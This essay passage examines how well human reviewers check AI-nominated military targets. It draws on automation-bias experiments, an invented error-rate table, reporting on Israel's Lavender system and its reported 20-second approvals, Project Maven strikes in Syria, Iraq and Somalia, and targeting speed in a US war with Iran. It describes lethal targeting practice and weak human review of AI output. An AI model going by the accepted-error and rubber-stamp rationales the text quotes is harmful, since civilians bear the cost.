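Time pressure is important in targeting, but there is relatively little evidence on its effects. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers slightly more often in harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. But those rounds had both less time and better-hidden aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from time pressure. Fatigue may matter as well. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports that people in an undersea threat-detection task relied on an automated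 aid fairly sensibly. The aid did not improve their detection when they were alert, and when tired they became more confident in their false alarms.

### What a reviewer adds: an invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that software nominates 1,000 people as targets and 100 of the nominations are wrong. A reviewer who sees little beyond the nominations catches 30 of the wrong ones and also rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones. The reviewer has approved all 925 remaining targets, but 70 of them, or 7.6%, are wrong, so most of the software's errors got through the review.

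A reviewer with independent evidence, such as recent surveillance by a different unit, might catch 80 of the wrong nominations while still rejecting 45 correct ones. They would then approve 875 targets, of which 20 are wrong. The table also includes a distrustful reviewer who rejects far more nominations but is no better at spotting the wrong ones.

| Review | Wrong nominations rejected | Correct nominations rejected | Targets approved | Approved targets that are wrong |
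|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10.0%) |
| Little beyond the nomination | 30 | 45 | 925 | 70 (7.6%) |
| Independent evidence | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| Distrustful, no independent evidence | 30 | 300 | 670 | 70 (10.4%) |

The distrustful reviewer looks the most demanding because they rejected a third of the nominations, but they approved as many wrong targets as the reviewer who rejected 75. An army that cites its rejection rate as proof of careful review would therefore need to show which nominations its reviewers reject.

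The evidence must also be independent of the software's mistake. If the system has attributed a phone to the wrong man, a second report based on the same attribution will only seem to confirm the nomination. Better software would make fewer wrong nominations, but reviewers might catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

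### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Most participants who deferred heavily were students or civilian volunteers, and their mistakes killed no one. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". Fear of killing civilians might make a real officer more careful, while exhaustion, anger or pressure to produce targets might make an officer less careful. The Israeli participants had more relevant experience, but they also judged simulated strikes and knew that researchers were studying them.

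The experiments also mostly test one person making one decision at a time, whereas a headquarters may have analysts, lawyers and a commander who can each stop a strike. Together they could catch far more errors than a lone volunteer if they examine different evidence, but extra signatures may add little if each person assumes that someone else has checked. Skitka's results with two-person crews suggest that adding people does not necessarily add effective checks, although students in a simulator are a weak basis for predicting how a trained staff will behave.

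The experimental findings bear more directly on how an army designs its review than on whether a particular strike was lawful. No error rate from an experiment can show that a given strike was unlawful, because the evidence against that target may have been strong and not every mistake breaks the law. But if commanders know that reviewers miss errors when they see little beyond the machine's output, and could feasibly show them more, the army will find it harder to argue that it has done everything feasible to verify its targets.

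## What is known about human review in recent wars

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), the report by +972 and Local Call that revealed the Israeli system, is the most detailed public account of what a reviewer checked in a real war. The journalist Yuval Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. They mostly described the war's early stages.

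### How Lavender nominated people

According to these officers, the army gave Lavender data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned their characteristics, then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People with high enough ratings became potential targets.

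Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. B., a senior officer, said this was the peak and that the number changed constantly, depending on the threshold the army set. When officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, and superiors shouted at them to bring more. He said that the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers when it used a broader definition of a Hamas operative. The 37,000 were therefore possible targets, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

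The error rate comes from a check by intelligence staff about two weeks into the war. They examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had selected someone.

### What the 20 seconds covered

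B. told Abraham, "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage," adding that he did dozens a day and contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. This was his own usual practice, not a measured average or a written rule, and other officers may have been slower or faster. But Abraham's sources described a common procedure for suspected junior militants, in which the only human check on the nomination was to make sure that the target was male.

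This check came after Lavender had nominated someone and before the army looked for him at home, so it was an approval of the target. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted an officer when the man entered his house. Officers also had to choose a bomb and consider the expected harm to civilians. B. said that permission to bomb depended on examining that expected harm, so it is wrong to say that the army spent only 20 seconds on each strike.

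But according to the officers, the later steps dealt with where the man was, how to kill him and who else would die, and none re-examined whether he was a militant. The review of civilian harm could also be limited. Two sources said the army set a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing individual cases. B. said the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. Officers sometimes did not verify that the target was inside the house before it was hit.

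The army checked that targets were men, which it could do just by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The check would also miss a male civil defence worker wrongly marked because his calls resembled a militant's, or a man wrongly marked because he shared a militant's name and nickname.

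At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, or about 46 shifts for each of a hundred reviewers. These calculations are illustrative, since nobody has reported that officers reviewed the whole list or that they all worked at B.'s pace. They suggest that longer reviews would have been feasible but would have required far more staff time.

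Some of the officers defended the trade-off. One said that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that errors had to be accepted in war. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reasonable worry about human judgement, but it is a better reason for using the software than for skipping the evidence. Even if a system is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer cannot tell which nominations are wrong without checking the evidence.

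Ten per cent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people wrongly marked, some of whom may never have been attacked. The staff tested one sample, but the threshold changed, and a lower threshold would probably have let in more mistakes. They measured affiliation with Hamas, which doesn't always make someone a lawful target. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in attacks on people Lavender had identified correctly. The number of civilians killed could therefore be far higher than 3,700, even if fewer than 3,700 wrongly marked people died.

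### The Israeli reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told +972 that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate. The IDF told the Guardian that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom it may attack. It also said that it assesses expected civilian harm for each target, not by category, and denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

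The accounts may differ partly because the IDF cites its directives while the officers describe what they did, and staff can ignore even a demanding directive. But the officers also said the army had authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence, which the IDF's account contradicts. Case files showing what analysts opened, and for how long, could settle the matter.

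The Guardian's coverage is not independent corroboration, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). Other evidence supports parts of the story. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, which fits the limits Abraham's sources described. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Neither finding confirms B.'s figure of 20 seconds. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the army uses AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems.

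Less is publicly known about how people reviewed the output of the Gospel, or Habsora, which nominates buildings as targets. The Conversation recounts an earlier +972 report in which a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" that generates targets almost automatically. Its reviewers face a different problem from Lavender's, because they can easily confirm that a building exists but need recent intelligence to know what it is used for and who is inside.

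### Maven in Syria and Iraq

The United States began Project Maven, an effort to use AI to find targets, in 2017. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts were then spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Engineers trained computer-vision models to alert analysts when something of interest appeared. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which combines such detections with other intelligence.

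One early case dates from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men inside were driving home from work at an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

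On this account, the software correctly found a vehicle. The commander had to decide whether the people in it were a threat, and it isn't clear what evidence the commander had or how long the decision took. A person approved the strike, but might never have considered it without Maven's detection.

A second case shows how hard it can be to establish that AI was involved at all. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped to identify the targets.

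The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026).

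The second answer undermines the first and makes it hard for the military to learn from its mistakes, because the military cannot compare errors in AI-supported strikes with errors in other strikes if it doesn't know which strikes used AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not covered the technology used to choose targets. We therefore cannot tell from Al-Rawi's death whether Maven produced an error, whether a reviewer missed one, or whether the people involved knew he was there.

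### Counting deaths in Somalia

Airwars has also tried to look beyond single cases. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which readers can easily calculate the deaths per strike.

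| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths was proportional to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

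Neither increase shows what Maven caused. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased civilian deaths without any AI. Maven might have contributed by finding more targets, or it might have prevented some deaths.

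A better test would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi can therefore fairly conclude that the records offer no evidence that Maven reduced harm, though they don't show that it increased harm either. Palantir told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but these figures cannot support that claim.

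Early versions of Maven needed checking. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures are not specific to Somalia, and they are weak evidence about the system that the United States used in Iran several years later.

### Speed in the Iran war

US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief told a House subcommittee on 14 May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds".

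A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer because many people can work at once. If ten people were reviewing at all times, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target on average. A hundred people could spend almost two and a half hours. Armies also list fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war, so much of the review may have taken place earlier. For those targets, the greater danger may be that nobody checks them again before the strike.

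The "seconds" figure is also a poor measure of review. Stanley did not specify which steps took seconds, and in the same statement he said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Some of the time saved may come from clerical work. In a March video quoted by KTVZ, he said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Automating that could leave people at least as much time as before to judge each target.

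Figures from Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, are less reassuring. He said that a 20-person team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the smaller team handled at least as many targets, each member handled, on average, at least a hundred times as many as a member of the 2003 cell. People can work at that rate only if software does most of what their predecessors did, including some of the gathering and comparing of evidence. To show that people still reviewed targets carefully, the Pentagon would need to publish how many people reviewed them, what they saw and how long they took.

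NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the military, lacked a clear understanding of how the military used AI in Iran. Mike Rogers, the chairman, said, "My plate is full already, I'm not looking for detail like that."

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. Their warning is informed opinion about a general risk, not an inside account of how officers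 reviewed targets in Iran.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest known mistake of the war occurred on its first day, when a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 168 children, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said officers had used outdated intelligence about the building, which had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon was still investigating in May.

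Congressional Democrats asked whether an AI error or automation bias had contributed to the school strike in Iran. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But public reporting has not established whether AI nominated the school as a target or influenced the decision to attack it. Maven's wide use in the war makes its involvement plausible but does not show that it caused the mistake.

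If the account of outdated intelligence is right, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps. Software could also have made the mistake more likely by passing an old label to the people approving targets before anyone rechecked it. In either case, a recent satellite image might have revealed the error if someone had looked at it and had time to question the target.
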